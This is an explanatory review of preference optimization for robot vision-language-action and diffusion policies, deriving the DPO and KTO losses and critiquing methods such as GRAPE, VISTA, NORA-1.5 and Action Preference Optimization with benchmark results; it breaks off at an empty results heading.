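# Preference optimization of vision-language-action and diffusion robot policies, 2024–2026

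## Pretrained robot policies and learning from comparisons

A robot policy is a program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Preference optimization is one way to fine-tune such a policy. Researchers take two attempts at the same task, mark one as better, and adjust the policy so that the better attempt becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The technique comes from language models, where people picked the better of two answers. Robotics researchers use the same terms, but most of their work ranks attempts automatically, using a simulator to check whether the robot finished the task or a coded cost function to score the motion.

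The method needs a policy that already succeeds some of the time, since otherwise it has no successes to rank above failures. In practice, this policy is a large pretrained model.

### What a vision-language-action model takes in and puts out

Most of these pretrained models are vision-language-action models (VLAs). *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines VLAs broadly, as models that generate actions from visual and linguistic input and build on at least one large vision or language model. This definition includes language models that write plans in English for another controller to carry out. The narrower definition that matters for preference training covers only models that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's actions directly.

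Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first model to be called a vision-language-action model. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) illustrates how it worked with a request to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. The model took the instruction and one camera image and output a short string of numbers for the gripper's target position, angle and opening width. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times before the can arrived. To produce the training data, workers steered 13 robots by remote control for 17 months and recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations.

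*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open model with the same general design as RT-2, which was closed. The OpenVLA model has 7 billion parameters, was trained on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations, and became a common starting point for preference training. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes its simple setup, in which the model receives one colour image and the instruction at each time step, has no memory of earlier images, and outputs one action.

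### Three ways of generating an action

Preference training mainly needs the probability that a policy will take a given action in a given situation. Whether this probability can be computed depends on how the policy generates its actions.

OpenVLA is a token-based policy. Its actions have seven dimensions, and for each dimension its developers cut the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data into 256 equal bins. The bin numbers replace the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary of the underlying language model, so that an action is in effect a seven-word sentence. The network outputs a probability for every bin, one dimension after another, and the log-probability of a whole action $a$ is a sum of seven terms:

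$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \log p_\theta(u_i \mid o, \ell, u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ its network weights, $o$ the observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $u_i$ the token for dimension $i$. The sum is exact, takes little compute, and can also be calculated for actions the policy did not take. Not every OpenVLA model allows this calculation. OpenVLA-OFT, the variant in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), replaces the output layer with one that produces continuous numbers, so it has no token probabilities.

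A diffusion policy starts from random noise and cleans it up. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, introduced the approach for robots that learn from demonstrations. Their policy draws a random action chunk, meaning a short sequence of future actions. A network then estimates how much of the chunk is noise, given the current camera images, and the policy subtracts part of the estimate and repeats. On a real robot they used 10 such steps, which took a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card. For training they add known noise $\varepsilon$ to a demonstrated chunk $A$ and penalise the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ for misjudging it:

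$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(o, A + \varepsilon, k) \rVert^2$$

where $k$ is the noise level. The attraction of all this is that human demonstrators often solve one task in several ways. An arm that has to push a T-shaped block can go round it on the left or on the right. The diffusion policy learned both routes and kept to one within each attempt, while the older methods that Chi and colleagues tested leaned to one side or wavered between the two.

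A diffusion policy's probability of producing a given action chunk is hard to compute because it is the total over countless sequences of partly denoised chunks that can end in that chunk. Lowering the squared error lowers an upper bound on the distance between the policy's distribution and the demonstrators', but not necessarily the distance itself.

Flow-matching policies are close relatives. *π0* (2024) brought the technique to a large VLA, and Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, built its successor, which can clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that are absent from its training data. In flow matching, a straight line connects a sample of noise $\omega$ to a demonstrated chunk $a$:

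$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

The velocity along this line is $a - \omega$, and the network learns to predict it from the intermediate point $a^\tau$, the images and the instruction. To generate an action, π0.5 starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities in 10 steps.

The only randomness is in the starting noise, so each chunk has a definite probability density. Computing it means taking the density of the starting noise and correcting for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the action space. This correction requires derivatives of the velocity with respect to every coordinate of the chunk. The robots in the π0.5 experiments have 18 or 19 action dimensions, so a chunk of 50 actions would have at least 900 coordinates. In *CrossVLA*, Liu (2026) judges the computation prohibitive inside a training loop and uses the negative of the velocity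 error as a surrogate log-probability.

π0.5 itself straddles the divide. Black and colleagues pretrained it on discrete action tokens, because that is faster, and then added a flow-matching component for the continuous actions that drive the robot. An exact probability is available for the tokens. It is not the probability of what the robot does.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its limits

All of these policies learn first by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each demonstrated action in the situation where the demonstrator took it:

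$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{(o,\ell,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ the set of demonstrations. For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the squared errors above take the place of the log-probability.

A policy that imitates failures will fail, so SFT data consist of successes. For the last training stage of π0.5, Black and colleagues kept only successful robot episodes below a length limit, which also discarded every recording of what goes wrong. Current practice is similar. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of a fine-tuning service, describes a loop in which developers collect demonstrations, train the policy and test it on the robot. They use the failures to decide what to demonstrate next, but the failures do not enter the loss.

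Robot datasets pool demonstrations from many experts, some of whom prioritized speed and others safety, without recording which. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *GRAPE* that imitating all of them confuses the policy and produces motions that serve none of these aims well. This is plausible, but the T-block experiment suggests that a sufficiently expressive policy can learn two styles without blending them. SFT still gives the policy no basis for choosing between them, because it weights careful and hasty demonstrations equally.

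Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, for language models, relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Robots have a further advantage, because a policy that fails half the time produces the losing example in each training pair without extra effort.

### From a comparison to a training loss

Let $x$ stand for the situation, that is, the instruction and the starting observation, and let $y$ be a behaviour, which may be one action, a chunk or a whole rollout. Suppose each behaviour has a reward $r(x,y)$, a score that nobody needs to observe directly. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into the probability that $y_w$ (the winner) beats $y_l$ (the loser):

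$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) \qquad (1)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better behaviour a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Next comes the question of what the policy should do with the reward. Simply maximising it is risky, because an estimated reward is reliable only for behaviours like those in the data. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy as SFT left it:

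$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \qquad (2)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over situations and the policy's own behaviours. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those behaviours. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy produces more of the behaviours that are rare under the reference. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference.

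Before 2023 the standard procedure was to fit a separate reward model to the comparisons using (1) and then to maximise (2) by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both steps. Objective (2) has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \qquad (3)$$

Dividing (2) by $-\beta$ and collecting terms gives the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution in (3), plus a term that does not involve $\pi$. The KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the policy in (3) maximizes (2). This policy multiplies the old policy's probability of each behaviour by a factor that grows with the behaviour's reward.

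The normalising constant $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is hopeless to compute. A single OpenVLA action already has $256^7$ possible values, about 72 million billion, and a rollout is a long string of actions. Rafailov and colleagues solved (3) for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) \qquad (4)$$

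Now put (4) into (1). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, because $Z$ depends on the situation and not on the behaviour, so the subtraction removes it. Replace the ideal policy $\pi^*$ by the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, ask for the weights that make the recorded comparisons most probable, and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) follows:

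$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \qquad (5)$$

The log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ measures how much the log-probability of behaviour $y$ has changed since preference training began. At the start, both log-ratios are zero and the loss for a pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the winner's log-ratio rises to 2 and the loser's falls to −3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the argument of $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.47. Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the largest updates for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it is implicit in the reference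 policy.

The constants cancel only if the winner and loser share the same $x$. Two answers to the same question always do, but two robot attempts do so only if the instruction and the starting scene match. If a cup is in a different place at the start of the second attempt, the two constants differ and (5) no longer follows from (1) and (2).

The labels can also conflict with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a judge who sometimes picks the worse option and never assigns a probability of exactly 1 when rewards are finite. A coded rule that always ranks success above failure corresponds to an infinite reward gap. On such pairs, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratios move further apart, and nothing in (5) limits how far they separate.

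### How the method reached robots

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using language models of up to 6 billion parameters. Before the end of 2023, other researchers had adapted the loss to image diffusion models. A diffusion policy is the same kind of model but generates robot actions instead of pixels. The first robot versions followed in 2024, including GRAPE, the first widely cited method to apply the loss to whole robot trajectories. The two fields were always close. Chelsea Finn, for example, co-authored both the DPO paper and π0.5.

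Liu wrote in 2026 that researchers had still studied DPO almost exclusively on token-based VLAs, the class for which (5) needs no approximation.

### Models and benchmarks in late 2026

OpenVLA, π0.5 and Diffusion Policy remain the reference points for this literature, though newer models of each kind exist. *π0.7* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, describes a successor to π0.5 that matches fine-tuned specialist models on a wide range of dexterous tasks and performs some tasks absent from its training data. The company offers its latest models through a hosted service, but the code for π0 and π0.5 is public, which partly explains why academic researchers still use them. Recent VLAs tend to be smaller than OpenVLA. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) reports that most of the underlying vision-language models have 2 to 4 billion parameters, and that the VLAs generate actions using diffusion, flow matching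 or discrete tokens.

Three simulated test beds appear repeatedly in this section. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 130 household-style manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimplerEnv, which reproduces two common real-robot setups so that researchers can test policies trained on real data without a robot. *ManiSkill3* (2024) is a simulator that runs many scenes in parallel on GPUs, which suits methods that need many rollouts.

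SimplerEnv has the best-documented agreement with real-robot results. Li and colleagues ran the same policies in simulation and on real robots, over about 1,500 episodes, and found a strong correlation. They aimed to preserve the ranking of policies and do not claim that success rates will match. The policies they tested had learned from real recordings. The correlation may not hold for a policy trained in the simulator, because it may have learned the simulator's quirks. Li and colleagues mention this hazard, citing earlier work on navigation.

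LIBERO is the most common benchmark, but it no longer separates strong models well. Papers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each, which vary the spatial layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. *Beyond Which* (2026) lists OpenVLA at an average success rate of 76.5% and several 2026 models at about 98%. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports 97% or more for models from a newer class, world-action models. Liu's *CrossVLA* quotes four suite scores for π0.5 after SFT, which average 96.9%. A preference method can therefore add more than 20 percentage points to OpenVLA's average on this benchmark, but at most about 3 to that of π0.5.

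Researchers have responded with altered versions of the same tasks. LIBERO-Plus, which *PAIR* (2026) uses alongside the original, changes the camera viewpoint, robot's initial state, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies the hardware setup. The most damaging single change lowers π0.5's score from 98.4% on the standard spatial suite to 75.2%.

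## Preference pairs made automatically from rollouts and cost functions

The loss in (5) needs pairs of attempts, with the better attempt in each pair labelled. Zhang and colleagues judged human labelling too slow and expensive to cover many tasks and aims, so they built GRAPE around a procedure that labels rollouts automatically. Two of the later methods below are presented as cheaper or broader alternatives to this procedure.

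### How GRAPE scores a trajectory

GRAPE runs the fine-tuned policy on a task several times (five in the published experiments) and records each attempt. In the real-robot experiments, the vision-language model Hamster uses the instruction and an image of the starting scene to divide the task into stages. If the instruction is to pick up a grape and place it in a black bowl, the stages are grasping the grape, moving it to the bowl and dropping it. Image-segmentation models then locate the keypoints, the positions that matter in each stage, such as the centres of the grape and the bowl.

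Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes short Python functions that return the costs for each stage. A function takes the gripper's position and the keypoints and returns a number, where zero or less means that the constraint holds. For the grasping stage, for example, one function returns the distance between gripper and grape. The cost of stage $i$ adds up the amounts by which the individual costs $c_{ij}$ exceed their tolerances $\tau_{ij}$, with weights $w_{ij}$:

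$$C_i(y) = \sum_j w_{ij} \max\big(0,\; c_{ij}(y) - \tau_{ij}\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues dropped the tolerances from this formula in their February 2025 revision, but they still describe adjusting the tolerances as the way to steer a policy towards safety or speed.

The score of a trajectory $y$ has three terms:

$$S(y) = \lambda_1 \log \pi(y \mid x) + \lambda_2\, e^{-\sum_i C_i(y)} + \lambda_3\, \mathbb{1}[\text{success}] \qquad (6)$$

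The self-score, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, is the log-probability the policy assigns to the trajectory, summed over all its actions. The cost term lies between 0 and 1, and the success indicator is 1 if the robot finished the task and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_3 = 2$, intending the three terms to contribute comparably.

They write the cost term as a product of one exponential per stage. A product of exponentials is the exponential of the sum, so ranking by this term is the same as ranking by total cost, and a cost of 1 lowers the score as much in the last stage as in the first. The algebra therefore does not support their explanation that the product captures how a bad early stage spoils the later ones.

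GRAPE ranks the trajectories for each task and pairs each of the top $m$ with each of the bottom $m$, giving $m^2$ pairs. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues paired only the best of the five rollouts with the worst. The datasets are very small for a model of OpenVLA's size. On the real robot, 75 rollouts over 15 tasks left 30 trajectories, and the simulated datasets had 80 trajectories for SimplerEnv and 20 for LIBERO. The policy then trains on the pairs with a trajectory-level version of (5) and produces new rollouts, and the cycle can repeat.

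Here are three invented attempts at the grape task.

| Attempt | Outcome | Steps | Mean log-probability per action | Self-score | Total cost | $S(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct pick and place | success | 40 | −1.5 | −60 | 0.6 | −0.600 + 0.005 + 2 = 1.405 |
| B: slow detour around an obstacle | success | 110 | −2.5 | −275 | 0.1 | −2.750 + 0.009 + 2 = −0.741 |
| C: misses the grape, then hovers until time runs out | failure | 120 | −0.5 | −60 | 1.5 | −0.600 + 0.002 + 0 = −0.598 |

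The log-probabilities correspond to typical token probabilities between 0.70 and 0.93, which is plausible for a policy trained by imitation. The ranking is A, C, B. With one pair per task, A is the winner and B is the loser, so training pushes the policy away from B, a successful attempt with the lowest cost, while C, the failure, is left out of the data. A failure ranks above a success whenever its log-probability is higher by more than about 200, since $0.01 \times 200 = 2$.

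### The ablation on SimplerEnv

Zhang and colleagues trained OpenVLA on pairs chosen in five ways and measured its success on SimplerEnv. They averaged the results over the original tasks and three groups of altered tasks, which had new objects, new sizes and shapes, or reworded instructions.

| How the pairs were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| No preference training (SFT only) | 29.5% |
| Score without the success indicator | 34.4% |
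| A random success against a random failure | 34.6% |
| Score without the cost term | 36.8% |
| Score without the self-score | 38.6% |
| Full score | 43.1% |

Random success–failure pairs add 5.1 percentage points to the SFT policy, and using the full score adds another 8.5. Taken at face value, this suggests that choosing which success and which failure to pair matters more than having one of each. Part of the full score's advantage may come from covering more tasks. A policy that succeeds 29.5% of the time fails all five attempts at a task in about one case in six. Success labels alone give no pair in those cases, while the full score still ranks the five failures.

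The result for the cost term is harder to accept. The term has a weight of 0.01 and can add at most 0.01 to the score. Removing it can change the order of two trajectories only if the rest of their scores are within 0.01 of each other, which for two successes means log-probabilities within 1 of each other. Those log-probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens, so such near-ties should be rare, and the runs with and without the cost term should have used nearly the same pairs. Yet their results differ by 6.3 points. Either the code scales the costs differently from the paper, or training twice on almost the same pairs can change the result by six points. In the second case, most of the differences in the table could be noise. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per variant and no spread across training runs, so the ablation can't show which explanation is right. It is decent evidence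 that the whole procedure improves on SFT in this simulator, but it only weakly supports conclusions about what any single term contributes.

Repeating the cycle helped little. Average success was 44.8% after a second round and 44.9% after a third.

### What the self-score rewards

A token's probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and every additional action lowers the self-score or leaves it unchanged. At an average of −1.5 per action, a trajectory of 40 steps scores −60 and one of 80 steps scores −120. Dividing by the number of steps would remove this length penalty, but (6) does not. The penalty can be useful because failed attempts often run until the time limit, which makes a preference for short trajectories a crude success detector. However, it also lowers the score of a trajectory that takes a careful detour.

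The other thing it rewards is familiarity. Suppose that (6) were the reward in (3), the formula for the ideal policy. A term $\lambda_1 \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the reward then changes the solution to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \lambda_1/\beta}\; e^{r'(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r'$ is the rest of the reward. Raising a distribution to a power above 1 makes its likely outcomes likelier and its unlikely ones rarer. GRAPE uses the score only for ranking, so the formula is an idealisation, but the direction is the same: the self-score pushes the policy to do more of what it already does most confidently.

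Zhang and colleagues expect this to make the policy more robust, but the benefit depends on how well confidence tracks quality. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence from driving. It uses a Waymo model that proposes 12 trajectories, all covering the next five seconds, which removes most of the length effect. On a 0-to-10 scale based on human ratings, the model's most probable trajectory scored 7.23, while the average over all 12 was 7.08. So probability indicates quality only weakly, and it is least reliable when a policy is stuck but confident, as in attempt C above.

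### Pairs from action noise and from visual tracks

Liu's *CrossVLA* compares single action chunks instead of whole trajectories. Liu runs the SFT policy, adds random noise to its actions at a level that rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and collects about 200 pairs of chosen and rejected chunks for each LIBERO suite. The paper gives no rule for selecting the chosen chunk, and the label's meaning depends on that rule. If the less noisy chunk is chosen, the label only favors the policy's own action over a noisier copy, and training reinforces the policy's existing behavior, much as the self-score does. If the chosen chunk comes from a successful rollout and the rejected chunk from a failed one, the label reflects the outcome, but a successful rollout can include poor chunks.

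Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make preference pairs without rollouts. Their method, VISTA, targets a known weakness of VLAs, that the predicted action may depend only weakly on the camera image. They measure this dependence in OpenVLA as the KL divergence between the token distributions it predicts from the true image and from a heavily noised copy. Across 100 rollouts on LIBERO's spatial suite, the divergence was larger in successful attempts than in failed ones, especially for the early tokens of a chunk.

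To make pairs, Chen and colleagues use a point tracker to follow 900 points through the frames of a demonstration. They discard the points that barely move and draw 16 of the remaining tracks onto the current image to show where the arm and the objects are about to go. The winner is the chunk of eight actions that the demonstrator took, and the loser is a chunk from another sample drawn at random from the same training batch. Both are evaluated on the same annotated image, so the constants in (4) cancel, as the derivation requires.

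These tracks aren't available when the robot is deployed, so VISTA ends with another stage of SFT on unannotated images. An extra loss in this stage pulls the policy's internal features towards those the track-trained model computes from the annotated images.

On LIBERO, average success rose from 76.3% for OpenVLA to 79.4% for VISTA, with gains between 1.8 points (goal suite) and 5.2 points (spatial suite). In these tests the robot executed four of the eight predicted actions before predicting again. When it executed all eight, the average rose from 70.5% to 73.5%, but success on the suite of long tasks fell by 3.4 points. Chen and colleagues also used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row. The test environment was absent from the training data. OpenVLA completed 3.31 tasks on average before VISTA and 3.34 after. For OpenVLA-OFT, the variant with continuous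 outputs, the average rose from 3.87 to 4.02.

VISTA's policies trained longer than the baselines. On most LIBERO suites, OpenVLA had 60,000 steps of SFT, and VISTA added 60,000 steps of preference training and another 20,000 to 30,000 of SFT. On CALVIN, doubling the training of plain OpenVLA-OFT did not improve it, so extra training is unlikely to explain VISTA's gain there, but no comparable check exists for the gain on LIBERO.

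An ablation on the spatial suite supports the staged design. Success was lower without the feature-matching loss, and lower still when Chen and colleagues mixed annotated and ordinary images in one round of SFT. Isolating the value of the preference comparisons would require a version that keeps the feature matching but learns from the annotated images by imitation, which they did not test.

I would expect that value to be limited to coarse errors.

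A randomly drawn action chunk is usually clearly wrong for the scene. For example, it may move the arm left when the tracks point right. Such a chunk provides little information about the difference between a firm grasp and a near miss.

### Pairs scored by a learned model

A world model is a network that predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. With one, researchers can compare actions that no robot has carried out. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *NORA-1.5*, take an image and an instruction from the training data, sample several chunks of five actions from the policy, and pass each chunk to a world model with 1.3 billion parameters. The world model $W$ predicts an embedding, a numerical summary of the resulting image, and the reward is higher the closer this prediction lies to the embedding $J(o_g)$ of a goal image. Another reward measures the distance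 between the sampled chunk $a$ and the demonstrated one, $a^*$:

$$R_{\text{goal}} = -\lVert J(o_g) - W(o_t, a) \rVert_1, \qquad R_{\text{action}} = -\lVert a^* - a \rVert_1 \qquad (7)$$

The combined reward is $R_{\text{goal}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{action}}$. For the goal image, Hung and colleagues tried both the last frame of the demonstration and a subgoal frame five steps ahead. Chunks with higher rewards become winners, and those with lower rewards become losers.

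The table below shows their success rates. One SimplerEnv protocol matches the look of the real scene, and the other varies it. The real-robot results cover 13 tasks with ten attempts each and come from a version of the policy that outputs tokens.

| Reward used to rank the pairs | SimplerEnv, matched | SimplerEnv, varied | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 77.9% | 70.7% | 94.5% | 56.9% |
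| Final goal | 76.4% | 72.5% | 95.0% | – |
| Subgoal | 78.7% | 72.2% | – | – |
| Action distance | 81.2% | 72.5% | 94.9% | 57.7% |
| Final goal + action distance | 82.8% | 71.9% | 94.8% | 61.5% |
| Subgoal + action distance | 79.0% | 73.0% | – | 70.0% |

No single reward works best in every setting. With the final-goal reward alone, the policy scored 1.5 points below SFT on the matched protocol, and most of the drop came from a task that asks the robot to move one object near another. Hung and colleagues point out that this task also requires avoiding obstacles, which an image of the finished scene does not convey. They also suspect that the world model's long-range guidance is noisy. Five actions move the arm only a short way, so all the candidates end far from the final image, and a small prediction error can reverse their ranking.

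Action distance, by contrast, is stable, but it amounts to imitating the demonstrator through comparisons, so it penalizes valid routes the demonstrator did not take. On the real robot, it added less than one point by itself. Subgoals and action distance together added 13.1 points, the most encouraging result in the table, although the sampling error of that gain is about six points with 130 attempts per policy.

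Later systems run the learned model for longer. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) trains an agent for the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* on DPO pairs built from rollouts in a video world model. A visual question-answering step scores the rollouts, and the game supplies only the opening scenes and the candidate action sequences. World models for robots tend to predict success too often because their training data are mostly successful demonstrations. *VLAW* (2026) addresses this bias by fine-tuning the world model on real rollouts that include failures. By November 2026, some papers focused on the problem, such as *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), which covers auditing the rewards that VLAs receive from imagined rollouts.

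A general vision-language model can also pick the winner directly. In the driving study, Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the recent camera images, the car's speed and route, and top-down drawings of the 12 proposed trajectories. Gemini chose one, and they paired it with each of the other 11. They also checked the choices against human ratings, a step that most automatic labelling lacks. The chosen trajectories scored 7.30, barely above the 7.23 for the trajectories that the driving model itself rated most probable.

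Training on these pairs still raised the rating from 7.84 to 8.16 for a model that had first imitated the trajectories people rated highest. Without that imitation stage, the rating rose only from 7.29 to 7.44, and the average distance from the trajectory that people preferred grew from 3.1 to 3.8 metres.

### How labelling errors reach the policy

Of the labels whose rule is known, only GRAPE's success indicator depends on whether the robot finished the task. VISTA's pairs are based on how well an action matches an image. Hung and colleagues' pairs use predicted resemblance to a goal image and similarity to a demonstration, and Gemini's choices are based on what it rates as sensible. A policy can improve on any of these other measures without getting better at the task, and how far this happens depends on the kind of error in the labels.

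Random errors are fairly harmless. Suppose that a comparison receives the wrong label with probability $\varepsilon$, independently each time. The expected loss for a gap $z = \beta[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]$ is then

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(z) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-z)$$

which is smallest at $z = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With 10% wrong labels the best gap is 2.2. The policy still learns to favour the better behaviour, only less strongly, and the direction reverses only if more than half the labels are wrong.

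Systematic errors can reverse the learned preference, because nearly every label on the affected behaviours is wrong in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' published cost code for the grape task contains an example. For the stage that moves the grape to the bowl, the code comment describes the distance between grape and bowl, but the function computes the distance between gripper and bowl. The function for the last stage, which should ensure that the grape rests in the bowl, does the same. The grape's position therefore doesn't affect the cost after the grasping stage, so an arm that closes beside the grape and moves to the bowl empty can have the same low cost as one that delivers it. The success indicator usually distinguishes the two. When all five attempts fail, however, only the self-score and the cost term differ between attempts, and one with an empty gripper and a high self-score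 can be chosen as the winner.

Success detectors make mistakes. A simulator can read off the positions of the objects, but on a real robot a person or a learned classifier has to judge. *VLAW* uses a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to judge from video whether the robot completed the instruction. If a detector is right 95% of the time on both successes and failures, and the policy succeeds in 30% of its attempts, about 11% of the apparent successes are really failures. If the policy succeeds in only 5% of its attempts, half of them are. Success labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where the policy has most to learn. Partly for this reason, the judge in *VLAW* has an adjustable threshold. A stricter setting admits fewer false successes but also rejects more real ones.

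Selecting the extremes makes this worse, because the top-scoring attempt out of five is the most likely to have a score that is too high. Repeated rounds can compound the error, because the updated policy produces more of whatever the labels wrongly rewarded and reaches situations the labelling model has not seen. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed learned simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits, and describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model. GRAPE also collects fresh rollouts in every round, but scores them with the same cost functions.

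## Preference labels that come from people

A person watching the robot would notice the empty gripper that GRAPE's cost code does not detect. People can also express preferences that no success detector covers, such as lifting a cup by its handle. They provide preference labels in three ways: an operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, a user ranks recordings of finished attempts, or someone steers the robot through the task twice, once in a wanted style and once in an unwanted one.

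### Taking over when the robot is about to fail

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned human takeovers into preference labels for token-based VLAs in *Human-Assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*. They call the method Action Preference Optimization (APO). The experiments described below are in an earlier version, *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, where the method is called HAPO.

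The policy first learns from expert demonstrations by SFT. The robot then works on the task while an operator watches. When the operator sees trouble coming, they take control with a SpaceMouse, a kind of 3D joystick, correct the motion and hand control back. The last 10 actions the policy took before the takeover count as undesirable, and all other actions in the attempt, including the operator's corrections, count as desirable. The real-robot demonstrations ran at 20 actions per second, and at that rate 10 actions take half a second.

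This rule is crude. If the gripper started towards the wrong side of a peg two seconds before the takeover, the rule labels most of the actions that caused the trouble as desirable. If a nervous operator takes over early, it labels the 10 preceding actions as undesirable even though they may have been fine.

The labels don't form pairs. A language model can answer the same question twice, but a robot that has knocked over a block can't return to the exact state before the mistake. The operator's correction starts from a later state than the policy's error, so (5) does not apply. Xia and colleagues therefore adapted Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method for language models that needs only a good-or-bad label for each output. With $\rho_\theta$ again standing for the log-ratio, each action $a$ has the value

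$$v(o,a) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\rho_\theta(a) - z_0\big) & \text{if } a \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(z_0 - \rho_\theta(a)\big) & \text{if } a \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) \qquad (8)$$

and training minimises the average of $-v$.

The term $z_0$ takes the place of the second action in a preference pair. According to (4), the average reward of the policy's own actions in a situation is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting this average from the reward of a recorded action removes $\log Z(x)$, just as subtracting a second action's reward would, and leaves $\beta(\rho_\theta - \mathrm{KL})$. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because KTO uses one estimate of $z_0$ for a whole batch. It computes this estimate by pairing each observation with an action from a different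 sample.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ deal with a peculiarity of action tokens. If the right bin is 129, a policy that chooses bin 130 makes a tiny error and one that chooses bin 10 makes a large one, but the token probabilities don't reflect this difference. Xia and colleagues convert the policy's predicted tokens back into a continuous action, measure its distance $l_i$ from the recorded action, and set

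$$w_i = \frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j}, \qquad \lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w_i}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w_i} \qquad (9)$$

where the sum runs over the batch. For illustration, take $\beta_D = \beta_U = 5$. A desirable action that the policy already nearly reproduces ($w = 0.05$) has weight 0.22, and one that it misses badly ($w = 0.4$) has weight 0.86. For undesirable actions the order is reversed, with weights of 0.78 and 0.14, so training concentrates on the failures that the policy would still repeat. The loss also skips the gripper token of undesirable actions, since an open gripper may be right even when the arm's movement is wrong.

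### Results of Action Preference Optimization

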